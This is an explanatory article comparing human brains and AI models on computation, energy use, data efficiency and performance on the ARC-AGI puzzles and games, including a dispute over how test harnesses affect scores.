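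Larger models do tend to be better when developers build them in the same way from similar data. But developers have also improved the data and the training methods, and they now let models reason at length before answering. In Artificial Analysis' *Mistral*, Mistral Large 4 scores 26 on the firm's own index at its high setting and 23 at its medium one, without any change in its size. (The firm estimates a score of 7 for GPT-4, but on an earlier version of the index with different tests, so the two models' scores aren't directly comparable.)

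It isn't obvious which of a model's parameters to count. Mistral Small 4 has 128 sub-networks but uses only four for each token, so about 6 billion of its 119 billion parameters are active at a time. Most of a brain's neurons aren't firing at any given moment either. Carlsmith thinks the average neuron fires only once every one to ten seconds.

### Eighteen years of computation

A count of operations avoids some of these problems, because it measures what a system does rather than how many parts it has. Carlsmith gives most weight to an estimate that starts from the brain's signals. Neurons communicate in brief electrical pulses, or spikes, and he multiplies the number of synapses by the rate at which spikes arrive and by the arithmetic needed to model the effect of each one:

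$$(10^{14}\text{ to }10^{15}) \times (0.1\text{ to }1) \times (1\text{ to }100) = 10^{13}\text{ to }10^{17}\text{ operations per second}$$

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that $10^{15}$ FLOP/s is enough to do any task a brain can do, given the right software, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than $10^{21}$ FLOP/s is needed. Both figures are estimates of what would be sufficient. He compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only bridge you know is made of steel. You can work out how many bricks would certainly be enough, but not the minimum, and it makes little sense to ask how many bricks the steel bridge is "equivalent" to.

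If the brain performs $10^{15}$ operations a second, it performs roughly $6 \times 10^{23}$ in the first 18 years of life, or about $5.7 \times 10^8$ seconds. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations to train Grok 4, its 2025 model, which is nearly 900 times the brain's total. Epoch finds that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a leading training run in March 2023, when GPT-4 was released, would have used around $10^{25}$ operations, about 20 times the brain's total. By this measure, training the models takes more computation than the brain performs by adulthood, but how much more depends on the estimate for the brain.

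| Operations per second in a brain | Total over 18 years | Grok 4's training as a multiple of that total |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{13}$ | $6 \times 10^{21}$ | 88,000 |
| $10^{15}$ | $6 \times 10^{23}$ | 880 |
| $10^{17}$ | $6 \times 10^{25}$ | 9 |
| $10^{21}$ | $6 \times 10^{29}$ | 0.0009 |

Grok 4's training and a childhood would involve equal amounts of computation if a brain performed about $9 \times 10^{17}$ operations a second. That rate is above the range Carlsmith favours, so the training probably involved more, but it is also well below $10^{21}$, so this is not certain.

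These comparisons give little support to Altman's argument. If a model has used 900 times as much computation as a teenager and still fails at things the teenager finds easy, it is the less efficient learner. Much of that computation goes into processing far more text than any person could read. The 18-year total for the brain leaves out evolution, which shaped the brain before birth, but the total for Grok 4 also leaves out experiments and abandoned models. Epoch AI finds that AI companies use many times as much computation on these as on the final training runs.

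### Energy for training and for use

Liu's claim about efficiency is strongest for training. A brain running on 20 watts for 18 years uses about 3,200 kilowatt-hours. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 310 million kilowatt-hours, about as much as 98,000 such brains would use. Epoch multiplies an estimated 246 million hours of use of Nvidia's H100 chips by the 700 watts each chip can draw. It then doubles the result to account for other equipment in the servers, adds a fifth for cooling and power conversion, and takes three quarters of the total because chips rarely run at full power. The number of hours is the least certain input because Epoch inferred it largely from vague public statements by xAI.

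Dividing energy by operations gives about 2.2 trillionths of a joule per operation for Grok 4, and about a hundredth of that for a brain at Carlsmith's central estimate. This gap is very uncertain because it depends on how much computation the brain performs. It almost disappears at $10^{13}$ operations a second and grows to about 11,000 times at $10^{17}$. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that AI hardware becomes roughly 40% more energy-efficient each year. At that rate, closing a hundredfold gap would take about 14 years.

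A company also trains a model once and then copies it, whereas every child has to learn from scratch. If 100 million people use a model like Grok 4, the energy used to train it works out to about 3 kilowatt-hours per person, which a brain uses in less than a week.

Liu's argument is much weaker for answering questions, because he compares power, the rate at which a machine uses energy. He estimates that GPT-4 needs 100 to 1,000 times the power of a brain, which is 2 to 20 kilowatts. But a high-power machine can use little energy on a task if it finishes quickly or serves many people at once. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman wrote that the average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 watt-hours, enough to run a brain for about a minute. Someone who took ten minutes to write the same answer would use about ten times as much energy in the brain alone.

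Altman's figure deserves some caution because it comes from the company that sells the product, it dates from June 2025, and he didn't explain how OpenAI measured it or what an average query is. It is also a poor guide to the energy use of agents, which may call a model hundreds of times in one job. A brain uses 160 watt-hours in an eight-hour working day, about as much as 470 average queries. An agent that used more than that to do a day's work would be less energy-efficient than the brain of the person it replaced. It might use that much in fewer than 470 calls, because agents often work with long documents and long records of their earlier work.

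### What people and GPT-6 Astra cost on the same games

ARC Prize, which runs Chollet's ARC tests, had both people and GPT-6 Astra play the unfamiliar puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the costs. ARC Prize paid people $115 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they completed. They attempted about nine games a session, so each attempt cost about $12.78 before bonuses. Astra's best run cost $18,817 with the harness that kept its reasoning between moves, and $26,098 with the standard one.

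Those totals cover the whole hidden test set, so they can't be compared directly with $12.78. But $18,817 would pay people for about 1,060 completed games, and the hidden set is almost certainly much smaller than that. Even with public games included, Astra solved only 167 combinations of game and effort level under both harnesses, across six levels of reasoning effort. So people were probably much cheaper. With the standard harness, Astra cost $49,791 with reasoning turned off and $26,098 at maximum effort, perhaps because it wasted fewer moves when it reasoned first.

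ARC Prize then calculates the cost of only the energy that the participants' brains used. At 20 watts for 90 minutes and 20 cents a kilowatt-hour, that energy costs 0.6 cents a session, or 0.067 cents a game. The fee was about 19,000 times as much because nearly all of it paid for the participants' time and willingness to take part.

The price of running a model has to cover chips and buildings as well as electricity, and usually includes some profit, so the gap between 0.067 cents and Astra's bill does not show that the model is millions of times less efficient. Training costs give an idea of electricity's share. Epoch puts Grok 4's training at $490 million and assumes that electricity costs 8 to 20 cents a kilowatt-hour, which makes power only 5 to 13 per cent of the total. Altman expects the cost of intelligence to fall almost to the cost of electricity once machines can build data centres,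 but until then prices mostly reflect the cost of chips and people's time.

### From physical quantities to intelligence

Physical comparisons are most useful as evidence that present-day computers are powerful enough to do what a brain does, which they are if Carlsmith's estimate is even roughly right. In 2020 a $10,000 chip could perform up to $10^{14}$ operations a second, so ten of them could reach his central estimate for the brain, and the Fugaku supercomputer was 400 times faster than that estimate. Nobody had human-level AI in 2020 because the software was missing. Carlsmith says this software could be extremely hard to create, even for someone with the hardware to run it.

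A system doesn't have to be as large as a brain to match its abilities, either. The brain had to grow from a genome, fit inside a skull and run on food, and it evolved from earlier brains rather than from a fresh design. An engineer without those limits might get the same abilities from fewer parts. Liu's one per cent is therefore weak evidence that models fall short of people, just as their use of 900 times a childhood's computation is weak evidence that they have caught up.

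Energy is more relevant to Altman's claim about a takeoff. If a model could do an AI researcher's job, the number of copies that could work at once would depend on how many chips and how much electricity each one needed. One modest data centre could give a company thousands of extra researchers if each copy ran on a few hundred watts, but the model might change the pace of research very little if each copy needed a megawatt.

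## How much data people and models need to learn

Sample efficiency means how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Dwarkesh argues that people are so much more sample-efficient than models that models built with today's methods cannot catch up.

He assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or roughly 200 million tokens by adulthood. Frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, and he calls the difference "close to a million fold". Ten trillion tokens is 50,000 times the human total, a hundred trillion is 500,000 times, and 200 trillion is a million times. His description therefore fits only the upper part of his range.

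The figure for people is also uncertain. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, estimates that children hear between 100,000 and a million words a month. Dwarkesh's rate is close to the top of that range. A child at the bottom would hear about 22 million words in 18 years, which makes a factor of a million realistic. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) treats all such comparisons as rough orders of magnitude, because web text is very different from what people say to children.

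Dwarkesh also compares people with self-driving cars. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. Even counting the teenager's 16 years of experience of the physical world, he says, Waymo and Tesla have needed at least a thousand to ten thousand times as much data. That estimate seems to depend on counting simulated driving. According to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, Waymo's system has driven more than 200 million real miles and billions of virtual ones. At 30 miles an hour, the real miles take 6.7 million hours, about 70 times the waking life of a 16-year-old. Three billion simulated miles would raise the ratio to about 1,100. The total also includes miles driven after the cars could already drive well, so it overstates how much data they needed to learn.

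His robot example is more convincing. A person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm or humanoid by remote control within hours, while AI systems trained on millions of hours of recorded demonstrations have not learned to do complex, open-ended tasks with such machines. The robots' bodies are evidently good enough for a lot of useful work, since they can do it when a person controls them.

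### Evolution and the senses

One objection is that evolution has already given people the equivalent of pretraining. Dwarkesh replies that the human genome is too small to hold the results. He puts it at 3 gigabytes, of which only 1 to 2 per cent codes for proteins, while the parameters of a frontier model take up terabytes. The genome is even smaller than he says, which strengthens his argument. It has about 3 billion letters, each of which can be one of four, so at two bits per letter it fits in about 0.75 gigabytes.

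This rules out the idea that babies are born with anything like a trained model's stored knowledge, but evolution could still have produced a very good learning procedure, which might take little space to describe. Dwarkesh accepts this, and suggests that evolution found the right settings for learning and the right goals for the brain to pursue. If so, the gap is real, but engineers may be able to discover its cause.

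Evolution probably helps more with some subjects than with others. Newborns prefer patterns that look like faces within minutes of birth. Adam Marblestone, a neuroscience-minded researcher formerly at DeepMind, told the publication Transformer that people may be better only at learning what is relevant in the human world. He would not expect them to have the same advantage in predicting how a protein folds. But reading is only about 5,000 years old, as *Reading Without a Reader* points out, and every child has to be taught it. Evolution can't have prepared people specifically for reading or programming, yet they learn both from far less material than models use.

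Another objection is that counting words leaves out everything people see, hear and touch. Dwarkesh estimates that including these would bring a person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. If a person took in 10 to 100 billion tokens and a model 10 to 100 trillion, the gap would shrink to a factor of 100 to 10,000. Dwarkesh replies that blind and deaf people miss much of this data and are just as intelligent. He adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language.

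The reply shows that people can do without any one sense, but not that they could do without sensory experience altogether, since a blind child still hears, touches things and moves around. A little evidence from models comes from BabyLM, a competition to train models on small amounts of text, which has a track where entrants can add images. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best image-and-text model scored 55.8 on language tasks and the best text-only model 63.0. Captioned photographs are a poor substitute for living in the world, though, so the result is weak evidence about what children get from their senses.

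### What a bigger model could save

Larger models learn more from each token. Since the brain has many more synapses than any model has parameters, perhaps models would learn as efficiently as people if they were big enough. Dwarkesh uses a well-known formula to argue that they would not.

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained several hundred models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and fitted an equation to the results. It is usually called the Chinchilla scaling law, after a model they built with its help:

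$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

$$E = 1.69,\quad A = 406.4,\quad B = 410.7,\quad a = 0.34,\quad b = 0.28$$

$L$ is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token in text it hasn't seen. $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second and third terms are the extra loss from having a finite model and finite data, respectively. $A$ and $B$ scale these terms, and the exponents $a$ and $b$ determine how fast they shrink as $N$ and $D$ grow.

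Training takes about $6ND$ arithmetic operations. For a fixed number of operations, the loss is lowest when

$$a\,\frac{A}{N^{a}} = b\,\frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

so in a model that makes the best use of its computation, the size penalty is $b/a$, or 0.82, times the data penalty. Now let the model become infinitely large. Its size penalty disappears, and the data penalty can grow to 1.82 times its old value before the loss is back where it started. If $D'$ is the smaller amount of data that gives this loss, then

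$$\frac{B}{D'^{\,b}} = \left(1 + \frac{b}{a}\right)\frac{B}{D^{b}}, \qquad \frac{D}{D'} = \left(1 + \frac{b}{a}\right)^{1/b} = 1.82^{1/0.28} \approx 8.5$$

$E$, $A$ and $B$ drop out, so the answer is the same for every model trained in this way. Infinitely many parameters would reduce the data needed by a factor of 8 or 9, which Dwarkesh rounds to 10. Counting only words, the gap in data between models and people is a factor of at least 50,000.

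The saving is different for models that don't balance size and data. Developers often train small models on much more text than the formula recommends, because small models are cheaper to run. Making a model infinitely large would cut the data it needs by a factor of about 58 if it started with 8 billion parameters and 16 trillion training tokens. The factor would be only about 3.3 for a model with 5 trillion parameters and 100 trillion tokens, which is in line with Dwarkesh's guesses about the frontier. Both savings are far too small to close the gap between models and people.

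The calculation extends a formula to infinitely large models, though the formula fits finite ones. It also assumes that the two penalties are independent, so more parameters can remove the size penalty but can't otherwise make up for missing data. And it is about loss, which is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

More importantly, the constants describe one learning method, in which a particular kind of network predicts the next token. A better method might have a smaller $B$ or a larger $b$. Halving the data penalty takes about 12 times as much text with $b = 0.28$, but would take about 3.4 times as much if $b$ were twice as large. Dwarkesh concludes that people are on "a different scaling curve altogether". The formula supports him if people are compared with larger versions of current models, but it doesn't limit what a different learning method could achieve.

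### Training with little text and plenty of computation

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, looked for such improvements. They note that the computation used in pretraining grows about fourfold a year, while the supply of web text grows by only 3 per cent. So they limited themselves to 200 million tokens of web text, Dwarkesh's figure for a childhood, but set no limit on computation.

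When text is scarce, developers can train a model on the same text repeatedly. Muennighoff and colleagues, cited in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), found that up to four passes over the same text are nearly as good as new text, after which the benefit falls off quickly. Kim and colleagues found that many more passes make models worse, because they start to memorise their training text. Adding parameters also eventually made models worse. With the standard method, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, which can't happen under the Chinchilla formula.

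They fixed much of this by increasing weight decay, a standard technique that discourages memorising by pulling the weights towards zero during training. The best setting for their largest models was about 30 times the usual one. With this change, larger models again did better than smaller ones. They also trained several models separately on the same text and averaged their predictions, which worked better than training one larger model.

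To measure the improvement, they calculated how much text the standard method would need to reach the same loss. Five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, averaged together, matched the standard method trained on 3.75 times as much text. By extending their curves to infinitely many models of infinite size, they estimated a limit of 5.17 times. That estimate already includes the benefit of unlimited size, so multiplying it by the 8.5 from the Chinchilla formula would count that benefit twice.

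They repeated the experiment with up to 1.6 billion tokens. Loss fell with more data at nearly the same rate under every method, with exponents between 0.23 and 0.24. So their changes seem to save a constant proportion of the data instead of making loss fall faster as data increases. We would expect this if Dwarkesh is right that something more fundamental is missing, although these were fairly simple changes to an existing method.

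Kim and colleagues found a larger reduction in data in a more practical test. They continued training a pretrained model with 3 billion parameters on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. Eight such models together averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2% for a single model trained on 73 billion tokens with other researchers' settings. Kim and colleagues count this as a 17.5-fold reduction. Some of it came from correcting poor settings, since processing fewer examples between weight updates was enough to raise the score from training on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%.

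Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) address the same problem in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*. They vary the task on each pass through the data, for example by hiding some tokens or making the model predict the text from right to left. They find this reduces memorising and lets models benefit from hundreds of passes. But even if models needed only a fifth as much data, they would still need about 10,000 times as many words as people, on the most favourable count.

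### Models with a child's allowance of words

In the BabyLM competition, entrants train a model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track, and the organisers measure how much it has learned. The competition began in 2023 and keeps both limits for its fourth round in 2026.

Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, review the results on grammar. The main test has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". A model passes an item if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability. The best BabyLM model gets 81% right after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Individual adults get around 90%, and their pooled answers are 96% correct. Children process grammar much as adults do by about age five, when they have heard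 some 50 million words.

These scores are closer to human performance than one would expect from the ratio of training data. Charpentier and colleagues found that some models in the 100-million-word track did about as well on this test as a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which Meta trained on trillions of tokens. Models evidently don't need trillions of tokens to learn basic grammar, so the total size of a frontier model's training data overstates how much it needed for this skill.

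Rarer constructions are much harder for models to learn. Bazin and colleagues report that a model trained on 10 million words scored 65% on a test of them, and that models are barely better than chance at forming questions and do not improve when the training data grows from 10 to 50 million words. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) finds that models level off at about 75% on the rules for what words like "himself" can refer to, even with 100 million words, while children reach 90% by the age of six. *Baby Scale* (2026) reports that models trained on what individual children heard kept improving at grammar with more data, but their knowledge of meanings and of the world improved much less.

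Most of these models also have the advantage of going over their text between 3 and 10 times, while a child hears a sentence once. The organisers of the early rounds argued that people can return to their memories, but Bazin and colleagues object that the organisers gave no evidence that this is equivalent to repeated training. Ten passes over 100 million words expose a model to a billion words, about 20 times what a five-year-old has heard.

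The third round limited models to ten passes over their training data. The organisers retrained GPT-BERT, the previous year's winner, under the new limit. The round attracted 32 models, but none in the 100-million-word track beat GPT-BERT, whose best version scored 63.0 on language tasks, while the best new entry scored 58.4. In the 10-million-word track, the best new entry slightly beat GPT-BERT, 58.3 to 57.3. Progress at this scale seems fairly slow, although far less money and effort goes into it than into frontier models.

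Bazin and colleagues describe models that got the same grammar score whether they trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children or on the same amount of Wikipedia. If conversation with children were unusually easy to learn from, the models trained on it should have scored higher. Children's advantage therefore probably lies in how they learn, or in things a transcript leaves out, such as gestures and the objects people are pointing at.

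### Learning a new task after an education

A model could be very inefficient at acquiring general knowledge from scratch and still learn something new quickly once it has that knowledge. For most practical purposes, this later learning matters more, since nobody has to repeat the pretraining for each new job.

In children, the first kind of learning speeds up the second. Frank analysed parents' reports of the words that 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months could say, in English, Norwegian and Japanese. His model treats each word as a bucket that fills a little whenever the child hears it. In simplified form, the odds that a child says a particular word are proportional to

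$$t^{\kappa}$$

where $t$ is the child's age and $\kappa$ measures acceleration. If every hearing counted equally, $\kappa$ would be 1, and the odds would double as the child's age doubled. The estimates were between 10.6 and 13.3. At 10.6, doubling the age multiplies the odds by about 1,550. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, whereas a preschooler may hear "ibex" a few times at the zoo and use it the next day.

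Frank then trained small language models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, about what a three-year-old has heard. The models' equivalent of $\kappa$ was close to 1, so they got no better at learning new words as they learned more. Part of the difference may come from children's brains maturing and their speech improving, which have no counterpart in the models. He also measured the children by what they said and the models by how well they predicted words, so the two aren't perfectly comparable.

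Much larger models do learn quickly from a few examples in their context window, but this ability also takes a lot of data to develop. Charpentier and colleagues cite research showing that the internal mechanisms it requires appear only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, which is 12 to 25 times Dwarkesh's figure for a whole childhood. Frontier models train on far more than that, so Frank's result doesn't show that they learn new words slowly once trained.

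Dwarkesh thinks models learn inefficiently even after pretraining. AI companies hire hundreds of experts for each skill they want to add, including specialists who turn old documents into polished Word files. He says an educated person doesn't need 100 professors to learn a new programming language. A student might try a textbook problem once or twice, while reinforcement learning can have a model try each one hundreds or thousands of times.

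The companies in these examples may buy more data than a model needs to become competent, because they want a product that is reliable for millions of customers. A person who can write a short program in a new language after a weekend is far from that standard. Still, it is hard to believe they would pay billions of dollars a year for this data if a few good examples were enough.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a related argument in an interview with Dwarkesh in November 2025. He said that models are much worse than people at generalising, or applying what they have learned to new situations. He imagined two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks models resemble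 the first. That would explain why a model can do brilliantly on a test but, when asked to fix a bug, introduce a second bug and then bring back the first while fixing the second.

He also said that evolution might explain why people see and move so efficiently, but that people are also good at learning mathematics and programming, which are far too recent for evolution to explain. He took this as a sign that people simply have a better way of learning.

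The two students are an analogy, and Sutskever himself raised another explanation for the same observation. Developers may choose training tasks that resemble the tests, which would make the scores overstate what models can do elsewhere. Tests like Chollet's largely avoid this problem because people and models play the same unfamiliar games.

Transformer quotes Sutskever as saying that after years of scaling it is "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". He now runs his own AI company and has a stake in the idea that the field needs new research.

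### Computation saved and data saved

Estimates of algorithmic progress usually measure how much less computation a newer method needs to reach a fixed level of performance. They don't measure how much data it needs, and a method can save computation while using more data. Rapid progress on these estimates therefore doesn't necessarily show that models are closing the gap with people in how much data they need to learn.

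The Chinchilla formula, for example, predicts a loss of about 1.99 for a model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. It predicts that a model with 16 billion parameters trained on 1.3 trillion tokens would reach the same loss with a quarter of the computation. This counts as a fourfold improvement in algorithms, but the smaller model is less sample-efficient because it needs more than four times as much text.

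The methods of Kim and colleagues have the opposite effect. Training five large models and going over the text many times saves data but uses a great deal of computation, so it would count as a loss of efficiency in an estimate based on computation.

Dwarkesh doubts that sample efficiency during training has improved much in recent years. He thinks models have got better mainly because they are trained on more and better data. His evidence is that openly available models are only about four months behind the best closed ones. A competitor can collect a leading model's answers and train on them, but can't see its training methods, so if methods mattered most, catching up should take longer. This argument is plausible but indirect. Methods also spread when companies publish papers or researchers change jobs, and a rival might discover them independently.

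### When inefficient learning is good enough

Inefficient learning may not matter if the cost of training is spread over enough use. A company can train a model once on all the public code on GitHub, then use it in billions of sessions. A person who had to read all that code to become a competent programmer would never finish, and even if they did, they could work on only one project at a time. Dwarkesh accepts this, and thinks it explains why AI companies earn so much even though their models learn less efficiently than people.

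This works only for tasks that the training data covers. Dwarkesh thinks that even software engineers often face problems far outside that data, and says he would bet that demand for engineers will be higher in 2028 than it is now. How much other work is like this depends more on the jobs than on AI.

AI research is the most important case for Altman's claim about a takeoff. According to Dwarkesh, the companies plan to automate AI research first, then use the automated researchers to find a way to learn from less data. This could work without human-like learning if most research consists of tasks that developers can train models on in advance, such as writing code and running experiments. It would be much harder if finding a better learning method itself requires human-like learning, which models lack.

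## Tests on games and puzzles never seen before

A model that needs enormous amounts of training data may still handle new problems well once trained. The main controlled test of this ability is ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles and games that Chollet started in 2019 and the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation now runs. People and models get the same unfamiliar problems, without practicing on them first. Five AI companies sponsored development of the newest version, and ARC Prize has an outside academic panel to audit how it verifies scores.

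### Grid puzzles, from 2019 to near-perfect scores

Each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. One rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to fill every closed shape with red. The puzzles need only basic ideas such as objects and symmetry, and no two share a rule, so remembering old answers doesn't help. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried the hidden puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

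Computers did badly for years. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the third version, reports that the winner of the first public contest, in 2020, scored about 20% by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Training larger language models on more text made little difference. Scores rose sharply only from late 2024, when OpenAI's o1 and o3 models began to reason at length before answering.

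ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with the same format but several interacting rules in each puzzle. People spend about five minutes on each puzzle, compared with 30 seconds in the first version. When ARC Prize published the results of its 2025 contest, the best commercial model it had verified solved 37.6% of the puzzles. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed top scores of 98.5% on the first version and 95.8% on the second.

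The foundation suspects that some of this progress came from practice on similar puzzles. When it tested Google's Gemini 3, it gave the model the puzzles as grids of numbers, in a prompt that mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The model still wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, which is the code ARC puzzles use. Its training data evidently included a lot of ARC material, though not necessarily the hidden puzzles. A developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train the model on the successful reasoning, millions of times over. After that, a hidden puzzle may not be very new to the model even if nobody has leaked it.

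### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of 135 small video games, each with at least six levels that build on one another. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player isn't told what the keys do, what the objects are or how to win, and has to find out by trying things. The game changes only when the player acts, so quick reactions don't help.

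The designers avoided letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green meaning "go", and tried to make each game different from all the others. They considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. Random play was meant to succeed on a level less than once in 10,000 tries, though the designers let the opening levels be easier.

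Only 25 of the games are public. ARC Prize uses another 55, the "semi-private" set, to test commercial models and keeps the last 55 for its own competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and work differently, so practising on the public games is less useful.

### Three figures for human performance

ARC Prize tested 414 candidate games on members of the public at a testing centre in San Francisco. The paper reports 486 participants and 2,893 attempts, while ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458 participants. Participants had one attempt at each game they played, and had never seen it before. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two of them finished every level.

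The claim that people can solve 100% of the games is true because of how ARC Prize chose them, so it is weak evidence of how well a typical person does. All ten people who tried the public game r11l finished it, but only two of 12 finished sp80 and two of 14 finished bp35. Across the 25 public games, the published results add up to 145 completed games in 342 attempts, or 42%. Some of the people who failed might have finished with more patience. The median failed attempt in the whole study lasted about six of the 20 minutes allowed, and participants earned a bonus for each game they finished, so they had a reason to move on from a hard one.

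A model scores 100% if it finishes every level of every game about as efficiently as the median person who completed that level. ARC Prize measures efficiency by the number of moves used. The baseline excludes people who gave up, so on the hardest levels it comes from very few players, and on the last level of sp80 from only two. ARC Prize originally used the second-best player, but switched to the median after finding that one lucky run could distort the baseline. The switch raised scores by about half a point.

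The average tester did much worse than the "human" baseline of 100%. OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's records that the average tester would score 48% on the public games, with partial credit for unfinished ones. So a model that scores 50% might be about as good as the average tester.

### How the scoring works

If $h$ is the human baseline for a level and $a$ is the number of moves, or actions, that the model used, the model's score for that level is

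$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

and the score is zero if the model doesn't finish the level. This ratio is what ARC Prize calls action efficiency. Only moves that affect the game count towards $a$, so a model can think for as long as it likes between them.

Squaring the ratio makes wasted moves expensive. A model that needs twice as many moves as the baseline gets 25%, and one that needs four times as many gets about 6%, which is one reason steady improvement can look like a sudden jump on this test. ARC Prize stops a model after five times the baseline, so a completed level is worth at least 4%. The limit of 1.15 prevents one clever shortcut from making up for poor play elsewhere. (The paper's text puts the maximum for a level at 115%, but its formula squares 1.15 and so allows 132%.)

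Later levels carry more weight, because beating the opening ones may take only luck. In a game with $n$ levels, of which the model finishes the first $k$, the score is

$$E = \min\left(\frac{1 + 2 + \dots + k}{1 + 2 + \dots + n},\ \frac{1 \cdot S_1 + 2 \cdot S_2 + \dots + n \cdot S_n}{1 + 2 + \dots + n}\right)$$

The left term caps a model's score on each game at the share of the weight assigned to the levels it finished. The overall score is the average across games.

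### One level of ka59

The game ka59 shows why early models did so badly. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 played it. The first level has two characters and two outlined targets, and the player can switch between the characters. Opus 4.7 misinterpreted clicking as teleporting the character it was controlling, but the level could be completed despite this mistake, and the model finished it in 37 moves.

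On the second level, the player has to match shapes and push things. Opus 4.7 built on its mistake and decided it should click each target to fill it. It never finished the level and scored 2.04% for the game.

Opus 4.7's score of 2.04% implies a first-level baseline of about 28 moves, the number the median successful player needed. The game has seven levels, so the weights add up to 28 and the first level is worth at most 1/28 of the total, or 3.57%. To get 2.04%, Opus 4.7 must have scored about 57% on that level. The square root of 0.57 is about 0.756, and 0.756 × 37 moves is about 28. Opus 4.7 was therefore reasonably efficient on the first level even though it misunderstood the game.

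People also found ka59 hard. Three of the ten who tried it completed all seven levels, but three others never completed the first, and two completed only the first.

ARC Prize found similar problems across 160 recorded games. Models often identified what a key did without working out how this would help them win. They also mistook the games for familiar ones, such as Tetris or Breakout, and wasted moves following the wrong rules. GPT-5.5 often came up with the right idea but didn't commit to it, whereas Opus 4.7 tended to commit to a wrong one.

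### Results from March to November 2026

No model reached 1% when the test came out. Later scores depend partly on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface, while its Provider Adapter adds memory features that each developer designed for its own model.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score on the semi-private games | Harness |
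|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | Standard |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Standard |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | Not stated |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | Not stated |
| November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.1% | Not stated |
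| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | Not stated |

TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to score 100%, and that ARC Prize confirmed the result. ARC Prize's list of results doesn't show which harness produced each score, but its 99.95% entry for GPT-6 matches Astra's result with the Provider Adapter. The other recent scores may therefore also come from harnesses with extra memory.

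TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, even though the scores came from different harnesses. With the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement for about two months.

A model's score on the ARC-AGI-2 grid puzzles is a poor predictor of its score on the ARC-AGI-3 games. ARC Prize lists GPT-5.6 and Gemini 4 Argon at 92.5% and 91.3% on ARC-AGI-2, but at 7.8% and 97.5% on ARC-AGI-3. Some of the difference may be due to the harness. Many cheaper models still do badly at the games. Inception's Mercury 3 Preview, for example, scored 61.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and 0.17% on ARC-AGI-3.

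### The harness dispute

The Standard harness tells a model that it is playing a game and should try to win, then shows it the screen after each move. The model has no tools, but its whole visible reply stays in the conversation, so it can leave notes for itself.

OpenAI investigated the 7.8% score because it seemed suspiciously low for a model that had finished a Pokémon game. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the problem to two features of the harness. Modern models write private reasoning before a visible reply, and the harness discarded this reasoning after every move. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its earlier moves and short notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every move.

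The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. One screen has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the conversation could hold at most 42 screens. After a few dozen moves, the model began to lose the record of how the game had started, including what it had learned on the early levels.

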